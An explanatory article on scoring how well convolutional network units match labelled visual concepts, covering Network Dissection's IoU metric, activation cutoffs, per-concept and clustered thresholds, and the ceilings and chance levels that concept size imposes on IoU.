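# Scoring metrics and activation thresholds for matching units to visual concepts

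## How a unit is matched to a visual concept

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Interpretability research tries to work out what those intermediate numbers represent. A common approach in vision is to give one small part of a layer a plain English name, such as "dog detector" or "grass detector". To choose the name, researchers run the network on images in which people have outlined dogs, grass and many other things, and check which outlines best fit the places where that part responds most strongly.

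A *unit*, the part of the network that researchers name after a concept, is one scalar output. Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and there a unit is usually one channel, the output of one filter. The channel has a value at each position the filter visits, and the grid of those values for one image is the unit's *activation map*. Researchers compare this map with a *concept mask*, the set of pixels or images that annotators marked as containing a concept. They make the comparison on a *probe dataset*, a collection of labelled images that can be quite separate from the images used to train the network.

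Most later methods modify the procedure introduced in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Before it, people looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and wrote down what the patches had in common, which is slow for a layer with hundreds or thousands of units. *Network Dissection* treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining some concept and measures how good its outlines are. The network stays frozen, and the method needs only a forward pass over the images.

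### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues built the probe dataset by merging five existing collections, and called it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It has about 63,000 images, labeled with concepts from six categories. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the work, counts 1,197 concepts.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
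|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376, more than the stated total, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Bau and colleagues' released code assigns each label one primary category, where it has the widest coverage.

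A pixel can have several labels at once. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Software assigned the colour names. The compilers merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. These choices limit what the method can find. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if it responds to something Broden has no label for, however consistent the unit is.

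### From activation map to label

The first step is to run every image in Broden through the network and store the activation map of every unit in the layer of interest. The maps give, for each unit *k*, a long list of values, one for each spatial location in each image. From that list the method finds the level *T* that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all locations:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own activation threshold, so units with very different numerical ranges are "on" about equally often and can be compared. Even a unit with only weak responses has a top 0.5%, so it is included in the comparison.

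An activation map in a late layer is much coarser than the image, while the concept mask has the resolution of the annotation. The method therefore enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new point with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. For example, a point halfway between values of 2.1 and 1.8 gets 1.95. Pixels in the enlarged map with values at or above *T* are on and the rest are off, which gives a binary mask *M* for each image. Because the method computes *T* from the coarse map but applies it to the enlarged one, the share of pixels that are on may not be exactly 0.5%.

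Now there are two masks of the same size, *M* for the unit and *L* for the concept, and the score is their *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the area where both are on divided by the area where at least one is on:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The method sums the intersections over all images *x* in the dataset, sums the unions, and divides the first total by the second, so an image with a large dog counts more than an image with a small one. An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit's active region matches the concept exactly in every image, and an IoU of 0 that the two never overlap.

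The sums for a concept cover only images with at least one label from the concept's own category. Broden's texture photographs, for example, have no object labels, so if one showed a dog and were included in the sums for "dog", a dog unit's correct response would count as an error. The level *T* still comes from all the images, so within the subset a unit may be on for noticeably more or less than 0.5% of the pixels.

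The rule includes or excludes whole images, so unlabelled pixels in an included image count against the unit like any others. According to a comment in the released code, ignoring pixels that have no label in the category "does not work that well".

The method computes this score for every pairing of a unit with a concept and matches each unit to the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept; otherwise it gets no label. The method summarizes a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects. For example, a layer with ten units that detect dogs and one that detects grass has eleven detectors but two unique detectors.

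### A small example by hand

Suppose the probe dataset has two images, each with a 4×4 activation map, and the concept masks are also 4×4, so no enlargement is needed. A cutoff of 0.5% would select none of the 32 locations, so this example uses the top eighth, or four locations. Here is the first image, with its activations on the left, the unit's binary mask in the middle and the mask for "dog" on the right.

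```
 activation map        unit on       dog mask

0.1  0.3  0.2  0.0     0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
0.4  2.1  1.8  0.2     0 1 1 0       0 1 1 1
0.3  1.6  0.9  0.1     0 1 0 0       0 1 1 1
0.0  0.5  1.2  0.2     0 0 1 0       0 0 0 0
```

In the second image every activation is below 0.9, so the four highest of the 32 values are 2.1, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2. Any threshold between 0.9 and 1.2 separates these four from the rest, and this example uses *T* = 1.0.

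In the first image, the unit is on at four pixels and the dog covers six, with three pixels in common. The union is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7, so the IoU for this image alone is 3/7, or about 0.43. In the second image, a dog covers five pixels and the unit is on at none. This adds nothing to the intersection and five to the union, so the score over the dataset is 3/12 = 0.25. Averaging the two images' separate scores would have given 0.21. If the second image had only texture labels, the category rule would have removed it from the sum and the score would have stayed at 0.43.

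If grass covers the bottom row of both images, eight pixels in all, and the unit is on at one of them, the IoU for grass is 1/(4 + 8 − 1), or about 0.09. This is also above the 0.04 threshold, so the unit counts as a detector of both dog and grass. It gets the label "dog" only because the IoU for dog is higher, at 0.25.

Units in real networks can also respond to more than the concept they are matched to. Among the best matches that Bau and colleagues display for the image classifier GoogLeNet, a "dog" unit with an IoU of 0.152 also responds to horses, and an "airplane" unit with an IoU of 0.144 responds to white ellipsoids in general. None of the displayed scores is close to 1. A "train" unit in ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier, reaches 0.293, while the two best "house" units in the classifier VGG-16 score 0.070 each.

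### Three choices

The 0.5% is the *activation cutoff*. Neither the network nor the labels determine it, and changing it makes each unit's mask larger or smaller. In the example, lowering *T* to 0.9 adds a fifth pixel to the mask, inside the dog, and raises the score from 0.25 to 0.33, although the unit itself has not changed. A script in the authors' 2020 code, *dissect_all.sh*, sets the cutoff at 1% instead.

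IoU penalizes a unit equally for activating on a pixel outside the concept and for missing a pixel inside it. Other scores weight these two errors differently or don't use a binary mask.

The *acceptance threshold* of 0.04 requires the two masks to share one pixel in 25 of their combined area. Bau and colleagues write that using other thresholds changes the number of detectors in every network, but the order of the networks remains stable.

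Smaller implementation choices also affect the results. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the software, comes with a warning that its results differ slightly from the original's because it enlarges the activation maps with a different function. The original code also counts units in two ways. Its bar graph for a single layer counts each unit once, under its best label. A script for comparing networks takes each unit's best label in every category, so a unit whose best object and best texture both score above 0.04 counts toward both the object and texture totals.

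### What researchers have concluded from the counts

Bau and colleagues first checked the labels against human judgement. They used a version of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units met this condition, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for them, against 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, and Bau and colleagues attributed the gap to Broden's limited vocabulary for simple patterns.

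This is decent evidence that the labels in the last layer describe what activates the units most, but weaker evidence that the labels have the right breadth. The raters saw only the top responses, so they could accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, or "dog" for a unit that doesn't respond to most dogs.

The counts of unique detectors have also been used to test whether it makes sense to name single units. Earlier work had found that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. This is the best controlled of the comparisons, because the number of units, the images and the information in the layer are the same with and without the rotation. In the journal version, Zhou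 and colleagues also retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on top of a rotated layer, and it classified about as well as one retrained without the rotation (51.7% accuracy against 51.9%). They concluded that interpretability, meaning alignment with human concepts, is a separate property from the power to classify.

Other conclusions come from comparing networks that differ in more ways. Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet above VGG, VGG above GoogLeNet and GoogLeNet above AlexNet by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, and suggested that depth helps. They found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, than in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection sorted by object. Networks that had learned from unlabelled data, through tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting sound, had many texture detectors but few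 object detectors. One that had learned to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if units represent things the task requires. The counts also gave a reason for caution about batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Adding it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left the network with markedly fewer detectors.

How much weight such rankings can bear depends partly on what one counts. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give both totals for object concepts:

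| Network | Trained on | Object detectors | Unique object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

ResNet has more object detectors when trained on ImageNet but more unique object detectors when trained on Places, so which network counts as more interpretable depends on the measure. The counts differ because many units have the same label. The 858 units share 75 labels, and "dog" is the most common label in the networks trained on ImageNet.

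The number of unique detectors also depends on the size of the layer. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768, they found many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, but increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in the layer they compared with AlexNet's 256. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units puts VGG first instead of ResNet. Zhou and colleagues also report this ratio, but they keep the undivided count as their measure of interpretability because they say it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a layer.

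## Choosing the activation cutoff

The activation cutoff determines how much of a unit's response is compared with a concept. The standard cutoff keeps the top 0.5% of activations and treats all other locations as off, whether their activation is zero or just below the cutoff.

A looser cutoff makes the unit's mask larger, which raises the score of some concepts and lowers that of others. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite IoU in a form that makes this easy to follow. Slightly simplified, it is

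$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{N + E}$$

where *I* is the number of pixels where unit and concept are both on, *N* is the number where the unit is on, and *E* is the number of concept pixels where the unit is off. The cutoff sets *N*. Suppose it loosens a little, and a share *r* of the pixels that come on lie inside the concept. Those pixels move from *E* to *I*, so the denominator grows only by the pixels outside the concept. The IoU rises if

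$$r > \frac{\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

If a concept has an IoU of 0.10, loosening the cutoff raises that score as long as a little over 9% of the newly included pixels show the concept. A colour that covers a tenth of the dataset would meet this condition even if the new pixels fell at random, but horses would not, because they cover too little of the dataset. So a looser cutoff can change a unit's label from "horse" to "brown" even if the unit's weaker activations have nothing to do with brown.

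### A fixed share of the activations

The original method keeps the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, whatever the concept. This takes little computation because each unit needs only one threshold. Setting the threshold also requires no labels, so nobody can tune it to favour a particular concept. The drawback is that a unit that responds to sky gets a mask about the same size as one that responds to door handles.

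Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, doubled the share of activations above the cutoff to 1%, but still set one cutoff for each unit. They give no reason for the change. They also replaced human annotations with labels from a segmentation model, a separate network trained to outline objects, which covered 1,825 concepts. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Because so much else changed, comparing these counts with those from 2017 can't isolate the effect of the larger share.

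The same researchers use other levels for other purposes. Zhou and colleagues cut at the top 0.2 of a unit's activations within a single photograph to show which regions led to a classifier's prediction. Bau and colleagues tested whether an "airplane" unit's peak activation in an image could be used to classify the image as containing an airplane or not. A level of 23.4 gave 85.6% balanced accuracy, which weights images with and without airplanes equally. They also used the 1% level in experiments on an image generator. When they forced 20 "door" units up to that level at one spot in a generated picture of a church, a door often appeared if the spot was on a building, and almost never if it was on a tree or in the sky.

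### What happens when the share changes

Zhou and colleagues varied the cutoff from 0.25% to 4% on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The method found fewer objects at cutoffs below 0.5%, and it labelled more units as colours, textures and large regions at cutoffs above that. The standard value of 0.5% therefore seems to be close to where object labels are most common, so a count of object detectors depends on the cutoff as well as the network.

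They also examined two units in detail and plotted the IoU of every concept that was the best match at one or more cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.5%, one unit best matched paintings and the other horses. At the loosest cutoffs, "brown" was the best match for both.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both units are sensitive to brown in general, and that the tight cutoff shows what each one is selective for. The inequality above gives a reason to doubt the first conclusion, since a common colour can score higher with a larger mask whether or not the unit responds to it. The second conclusion holds either way, because the two units respond most strongly to quite different things, and giving both the same label hides the difference.

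### A cutoff for each unit and concept

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, let the labels help to set the level. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers, and again took the concept masks from a segmentation model, this time run on the generated pictures. For every pairing of a unit *u* with a concept *c* they chose the level at which the unit's mask is most informative about the concept:

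$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t; L_c)}{H(M_t, L_c)}$$

Here *M* is the unit's mask at level *t* and *L* is the concept mask. The numerator is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(M;L) = \sum_{m,l} p(m,l)\,\log\frac{p(m,l)}{p(m)\,p(l)}$$

The sum runs over the four combinations of on and off, and *p*(*m*,*l*) is the share of pixels with each combination. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair:

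$$H(M,L) = -\sum_{m,l} p(m,l)\,\log p(m,l)$$

The ratio of the two, called the *information quality ratio*, is 0 if the masks are independent and 1 if each determines the other. IoU is still the score once the level is set. Bau and colleagues chose the levels on a separate validation set. Choosing them on the images used for scoring would inflate the score by fitting the levels to chance features of those images.

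The two-image dog example from the previous section gives an idea of how the rule behaves. The dogs cover 11 of the 32 pixels.

| Level | Pixels on | Of these, on a dog | IoU | Information quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Of these three levels, the rule selects 1.5, where every active pixel is on a dog, although IoU is highest at 0.9. The two metrics differ more for grass, which covers 8 of the 32 pixels. At level 1.0 the unit is on at four pixels, and one of them is on grass, as expected by chance. The information quality ratio is therefore exactly 0, yet the IoU of 0.09 is high enough for the unit to count as a grass detector. Randomly active pixels also carry no information about brown, so setting the level this way gives some protection against the drift towards colours.

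When each concept has its own cutoff, "on" no longer has one meaning for a unit. The mask compared with "sofa" may be much smaller than the mask compared with "ceiling", and the winning label describes the unit only at the cutoff chosen for that label. Scores are also not comparable with those from a cutoff that keeps a fixed share of activations. Bau and colleagues report an IoU of 0.34 for a "table" unit and 0.29 for a "sofa" unit. These are high by the standards of the 2017 results, but they chose the cutoff to suit each concept, and their generators produced only dining rooms or living rooms.

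GAN Dissection checked its labels against people's descriptions for the 512 units in one layer of a living room generator. Between five and nine people described each unit in a word or two after looking at its top images, and for 201 units at least half of the people used the same word. The method gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases the label matched the human word, and most of the others were closely related words, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels.

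The five failures are relevant to the choice of cutoff. People had seen only the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the method had used 1,000. One unit highlighted mostly sofas and few ceilings in the top 20, so it looked like a sofa unit. Over the 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings, and the method labelled it "ceiling". It is hard to call either label wrong, because they describe different parts of the unit's range. Such conflicts were rare here, but the test covered only units on which people agreed, which are probably easier to label.

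Bau and colleagues did not keep this rule in their 2020 work, where they applied the fixed 1% cutoff to a GAN as well as to the classifier.

### A cutoff tuned on other units

Researchers can also tune the cutoff on a separate set of units whose concepts they already know. They try several cutoffs, keep the one that most often ranks the correct concept first, and apply it unchanged to the remaining units.

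Suitable units are not hard to find if "unit" is defined broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of a network's input. This includes linear probes, which are weighted sums of neurons that researchers train to detect a chosen concept, so their target is known.

Tuning of this kind makes it fairer to compare scores, because each score gets the cutoff that suits it best. It also leaves less room for overfitting than choosing a separate cutoff for every pair of unit and concept. However, a cutoff tuned on some units may not suit others. If every class has the same number of images, an output unit for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes should be on for about 0.1% of the images. A hidden unit that responds to dogs of any breed should be on for more than 10%, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds. A cutoff tuned on the output units would therefore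 cover only a small part of the hidden unit's correct responses.

### Several ranges for one unit

All these methods use one threshold per mask and treat all activations above it as the unit's response. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that this leaves out most of what a unit does. They build on *compositional explanations*, a method that Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas introduced in 2020. Instead of a single concept, it labels a unit with a logical formula, such as "(cat OR car) AND white", chosen for having the highest IoU.

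They began with their own sweep on 100 randomly chosen units, covering the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations. They then tested ranges that start at a tiny positive value and reach up to the same six quantiles. For each range, they recorded which categories the labels came from.

When ranges start from the highest activations, objects do better in narrow ranges and colours do better in wide ones, which agrees with the result of Zhou and colleagues. Ranges that start from the lowest activations give a different mix of categories, even when their nominal size is the same.

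La Rosa and colleagues infer that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. They consider the obvious alternative, that a bigger mask simply suits bigger concepts, and reject it on three grounds:

- A bigger mask also overlaps more with small concepts, so it should not favour any category.
- Colours and objects have similar average areas, yet they respond to the cutoff in opposite ways.
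- Ranges of equal size at the top and the bottom give different categories.

The first argument fails because a bigger mask also enlarges the union. For example, a mask that covers 20% of the pixels can't score above 0.05 for a concept that covers 1%. The second argument depends on how they measured area. IoU uses a concept's total area in the dataset, and the average colour appears in far more of Broden's images than the average object. If the areas are averages per image, the totals could still differ greatly.

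The comparison of the top and bottom ranges is much better evidence because it holds the size of the range roughly constant. It shows that strong and weak activations fall on different things, but not that the weak ones fall on anything in particular. The clustered method is more informative about what the weak ones fall on.

#### How the clustered method works

The method sorts all of a unit's non-zero activations over the probe dataset into five groups with K-means, which puts each value in the group whose average is nearest. Because activations are single numbers, the groups form five neighbouring ranges, each running from the group's lowest value to its highest. A location is on for a range if its activation lies within it. The method then searches for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range, so a unit gets five labels. The standard cutoff is the special case of one range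 that starts at the top 0.5% of activations and has no upper limit.

La Rosa and colleagues prefer clusters to equal percentiles because a percentile boundary could split the activations for a concept such as "car" between two ranges, so that neither range matches it well. K-means uses no labels, so it makes this less likely only if the activations for a concept happen to bunch together. La Rosa and colleagues list as a limitation that the labels depend on the clustering. They settled on five clusters after trying 10 and 15, which mostly repeated the same labels, with fewer than about 30% new.

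Using five ranges also requires five searches per unit, and each took about an hour with the existing method. Adding a quick upper estimate of a formula's IoU lets the program compute the exact score only for promising formulas. This cut the average number of exact computations from 39,656 to 129 and the search time to under two minutes.

#### Unspecialised activations

In the lowest ranges, many labels were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or of colours and very general concepts such as sky. A few of these labels recurred across many units. La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations carry no learned concepts, and got labels of this kind in every range. They concluded that the search converges to these labels by default when activations are random, and called ranges with such labels *unspecialised*.

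The count of unspecialised ranges covered 128 random units in each of two networks. The last layer of ResNet18 ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest range is the one next to zero. The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU, so its values can be negative and zero falls in the middle of them.

| Range | ResNet18, mean IoU | ResNet18, unspecialised | DenseNet161, mean IoU | DenseNet161, unspecialised |
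|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

In both networks, the unspecialised labels cluster around zero activation. DenseNet161 is the clearer case because its lowest activation range is far from zero and almost always specialised. Strongly negative activations can apparently be as specific as strongly positive ones, but a cutoff that selects only the highest activations will miss them.

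IoU is highest in the unspecialised ranges, where the labels mean least. These ranges contain many weak activations, and a union of common colours overlaps well with any large mask. In the paper's headline comparison, the average IoU over the five ranges of ResNet18 is 0.15, against 0.08 for formulas at the top 0.5% and 0.05 for single concepts. But La Rosa and colleagues point out that the two lowest ranges pull this average up, and the highest range alone scores 0.09. In general, a higher IoU at a looser cutoff is not evidence of a better label.

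A wider range at the top still accounts for slightly more of a unit's response on average, without worsening the other measures, though units vary widely. The highest cluster includes the top 0.5% of activations and extends below it. Its labels cover 22% of the pixels where the unit is on, compared with 15% for formulas at the standard cutoff. In both cases, the unit is on in 18% of the labelled area.

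#### Progressive specialisation

In layers with a ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues found *progressive specialisation* above the unspecialised ranges. The lower of these activations correspond to general concepts such as building or sky, and the higher ones to more specific objects. One unit, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The pattern is partly spatial, as the weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strongest ones.

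The ResNet18 results fit this description. Among images where a unit is active in a given range, the active region touches the label in 99% of images for the lowest range, then 91%, 56%, 35% and 21% for successively higher ranges. Narrower labels would cause this decline, but so would smaller active regions.

In some cases, the pattern may simply reflect the shape of the activation map. Activations usually fall off gradually around a peak, and bilinear upsampling smooths them further, so a unit that responds only to airplanes will have a ring of weaker values around each one, mostly over sky. The label "sky" for the middle range would then correctly describe where those activations are, but it would wrongly suggest that sky causes them.

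Some units have unrelated labels in different activation ranges. The labels of one unit included windmill, closet and amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, though they warn that this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units at the highest activations. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference, because five formulas of up to three concepts give many more chances for a mismatch than one formula does.

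### Fine selectivity or a small part of the unit

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that in both sweeps units match objects at tight cutoffs and colours at loose ones. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the cutoff tight, since a loose one hides what distinguishes a unit from its neighbours. La Rosa and colleagues reply that a label from the top 0.5% is a partial description that readers can easily mistake for a full one. A layer could look uninterpretable at the highest activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

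Their case is stronger if the network uses the weaker activations. They tested this by masking one range of activations at a time and counting how often the network's prediction changed.

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

The middle ranges matter about as much as the top, so labeling only the top leaves out activity that affects the output. But k-means doesn't make its groups equal in size, and activations after a ReLU usually pile up near zero, so the lower ranges probably contain far more locations than the top 0.5%. If so, a strong activation has much more influence than a weak one, which is a reason to look at the strong ones first. Masking the lowest range changes 9.7% of predictions, although 93% of its labels are the kind that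 random activations produce, which is a reason not to read too much into the test.

On this evidence, a tight cutoff is a sensible default for naming a unit, provided that the name states the range it covers, as in "the strongest 0.5% of this unit's activations fall on horses". The broader claim that "this unit detects horses" needs support from more than one cutoff. A quick check is to recompute the label at, say, 0.25%, 1% and 4%. If the label changes from "horse" to "animal" as the cutoff loosens, the unit may well have a broader concept than its top activations suggest. If it changes to a colour, running the same test on an untrained network at the same cutoff shows how often that colour scores highest without training. Scores that use the whole range of activations avoid the problem because they need no cutoff.

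### Compositional explanations since 2025

Later work on compositional explanations has not settled the choice of cutoff. In their 2025 paper on optimal explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin describe both the top 0.5% and clustering as usual ways to set the activation range, and they use the top 0.5% in their main experiments. They changed how to search for formulas. Earlier methods build formulas step by step and keep only the best few at each step, which can discard the beginning of the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm is guaranteed to find the allowed formula with the highest IoU.

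With the cutoff fixed and Broden as the probe dataset, the older search missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. Most of the differences involved other concepts, not just a rearrangement of the same ones. Where the two searches disagreed, mean IoU rose by only 0.002 to 0.004. So several formulas often fit a unit almost equally well, and a change of label between two cutoffs may sometimes come from the search rather than the unit. This applies to the 2023 sweep, which used the older search, but not to the sweep by Zhou and colleagues, who scored every single concept. The shift from objects to colours appears in both sweeps.

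The optimal search is also much slower for unspecialised ranges, because a great many formulas fit them about equally badly. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using the older search for these ranges, on the grounds that the best formula is of no interest.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human annotations with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any concept a user names. This widens the choice of labels, but the user still has to decide which activations to compare with the masks.

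*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) departs further from the quantile rule, as it starts from the concept instead of the unit. It collects a neuron's activations on all the inputs that contain the concept, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assigns the concept the range

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where τ is a width that the researcher chooses. The reasoning is that the activations for each concept follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own mean. Under that assumption a τ of 1 covers about 68% of the concept's inputs and a τ of 2 about 95%. Unlike a top quantile, the range has an upper end, so a very strong activation can fall outside it. And because the calculation uses only inputs that contain the concept, a narrow range is not yet a sign of selectivity: inputs without the concept may produce the same activations.

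## How concept size limits the IoU a unit can reach

The activation cutoff sets how many pixels a unit activates on, and the annotations set how many pixels a concept covers. By the definition of IoU, these two counts determine the highest IoU the pair can reach and the IoU it would get by chance.

### The ceiling

Let α be the fraction of pixels where the unit is on and *p* the *concept frequency*, the fraction of pixels that contain the concept. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller of the two masks, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

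$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(\alpha, p)}{\max(\alpha, p)}$$

A pair reaches this ceiling only if the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one. At the standard cutoff of 0.5%, a unit scores 0.05 if all its active pixels fall on a concept that covers 10% of the dataset.

For the IoU to exceed an acceptance threshold *t*, the concept frequency has to satisfy

$$t\alpha < p < \frac{\alpha}{t}$$

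With α = 0.005 and *t* = 0.04, this range runs from 0.02% to 12.5% of pixels, and no unit can match a concept outside it.

Broden has about 63,000 images, so at the standard cutoff a unit is on for an area equal to about 315 images. To meet the lower limit, a concept must cover at least 4% of that area, or about 12.6 images' worth of pixels. The average part label appears in 854 images, so it must cover about 1.5% of each image on average. An eye or a door handle can easily cover less.

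Zhou and colleagues describe a related problem but don't quantify it. They warn that a unit may detect something narrower than any Broden label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Its IoU for "chair" will then be low, and it may not count as a detector.

Other researchers have used size limits to save computing time. La Rosa and colleagues tested a shortcut that estimates the best IoU a formula could have from mask sizes alone, which made about 40% of the exact computations unnecessary. The later optimal search by La Rosa and Gilpin uses tighter bounds on IoU, based on the smallest and largest intersections and unions that a formula could still have.

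The ceiling also complicates comparisons between units that pass the threshold, because a unit with a lower IoU can be a more reliable sign of its concept. In results that MIT CSAIL published for a layer of 256 units, the best "car" unit has an IoU of 0.19 and the best "grass" unit 0.13. Suppose both units are active on 0.5% of pixels, and that cars cover 0.5% of pixels and grass covers 2%. The ceiling is then 1 for the car unit and 0.25 for the grass unit. Given their IoUs, 32% of the car unit's active pixels would be on cars, and 58% of the grass unit's would be on grass.

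### The chance level

Now suppose the unit has nothing to do with the concept, so that its active pixels fall on the concept no more and no less often than other pixels do. The intersection is then a fraction α*p* of all pixels, and

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha + p - \alpha p} = \frac{1}{1/\alpha + 1/p - 1}$$

For grass in the two-image example, where α is 1/8 and *p* is 1/4, this gives 1/(8 + 4 − 1) = 1/11, which matches the unit's score of 0.09.

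The table gives the ceiling first and the chance level second.

| Cutoff (α) | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.20 / 0.001 | 0.50 / 0.003 | 0.05 / 0.005 | 0.02 / 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.10 / 0.001 | 1.00 / 0.005 | 0.10 / 0.009 | 0.03 / 0.010 |
| 4% | 0.03 / 0.001 | 0.25 / 0.008 | 0.40 / 0.029 | 0.13 / 0.037 |
| 10% | 0.01 / 0.001 | 0.10 / 0.009 | 1.00 / 0.053 | 0.33 / 0.081 |

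The chance level is never higher than the smaller of α and *p*. At the standard cutoff, it can't exceed 0.005, an eighth of the acceptance threshold, whatever the size of the concept. At any cutoff up to 4%, it stays below 0.04 unless the concept covers every pixel. But at a cutoff of 10%, any concept that covers more than about 6% of pixels passes by chance.

The formula gives the expected score for one concept picked in advance, but the method picks the highest-scoring concept from more than a thousand. Active pixels also come in patches, so one coincidence can make a rare concept overlap several of them. The highest-scoring unrelated concept will therefore score somewhat above its own chance level.

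An empirical baseline avoids the assumption that pixels are independent. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) plots the best IoU of each unit in a late layer of ResNet18 beside IoU scores for random pairings. The scores for random pairings are much lower.

### Only some images count

The calculation so far treats the dataset as a single pool, but the sums for a concept cover only images with a label from its category. The relevant α and *p* are therefore the fractions within that subset. The code that Bau and colleagues released has a separate function that counts a unit's active pixels in these images, and the version that counts them in all images is commented out.

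Let *q* be the share of the dataset that belongs to the subset, and *f* the share of the unit's active pixels that fall inside it. All of the concept's pixels are in the subset, so

$$\alpha_{\text{sub}} = \frac{\alpha f}{q}, \qquad p_{\text{sub}} = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ceiling is a ratio of the two, so *q* cancels and the ceiling changes only because the method ignores activity outside the subset. The chance level does depend on *q*, and rises by a factor of roughly 1/*q* if all of the unit's activity is inside the subset.

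For colours the rule changes almost nothing, because software gave every pixel a colour name. It changes much more for textures, because their labels all come from one collection of texture photographs. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,640 of these photographs in its cleaned-up version of Broden, which is about 9% of the size of the original dataset. The average texture has 140 images, so it covers 0.22% of the whole dataset but 2.5% of the texture photographs.

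At the standard cutoff, a unit's active pixels cover an area equal to 315 whole images. The highest IoU the unit can reach for an average texture, and the IoU expected by chance, both depend on how much of this area lies in texture photographs.

| Active pixels in texture photographs | α within the subset | Ceiling | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (spread evenly) | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.004 |
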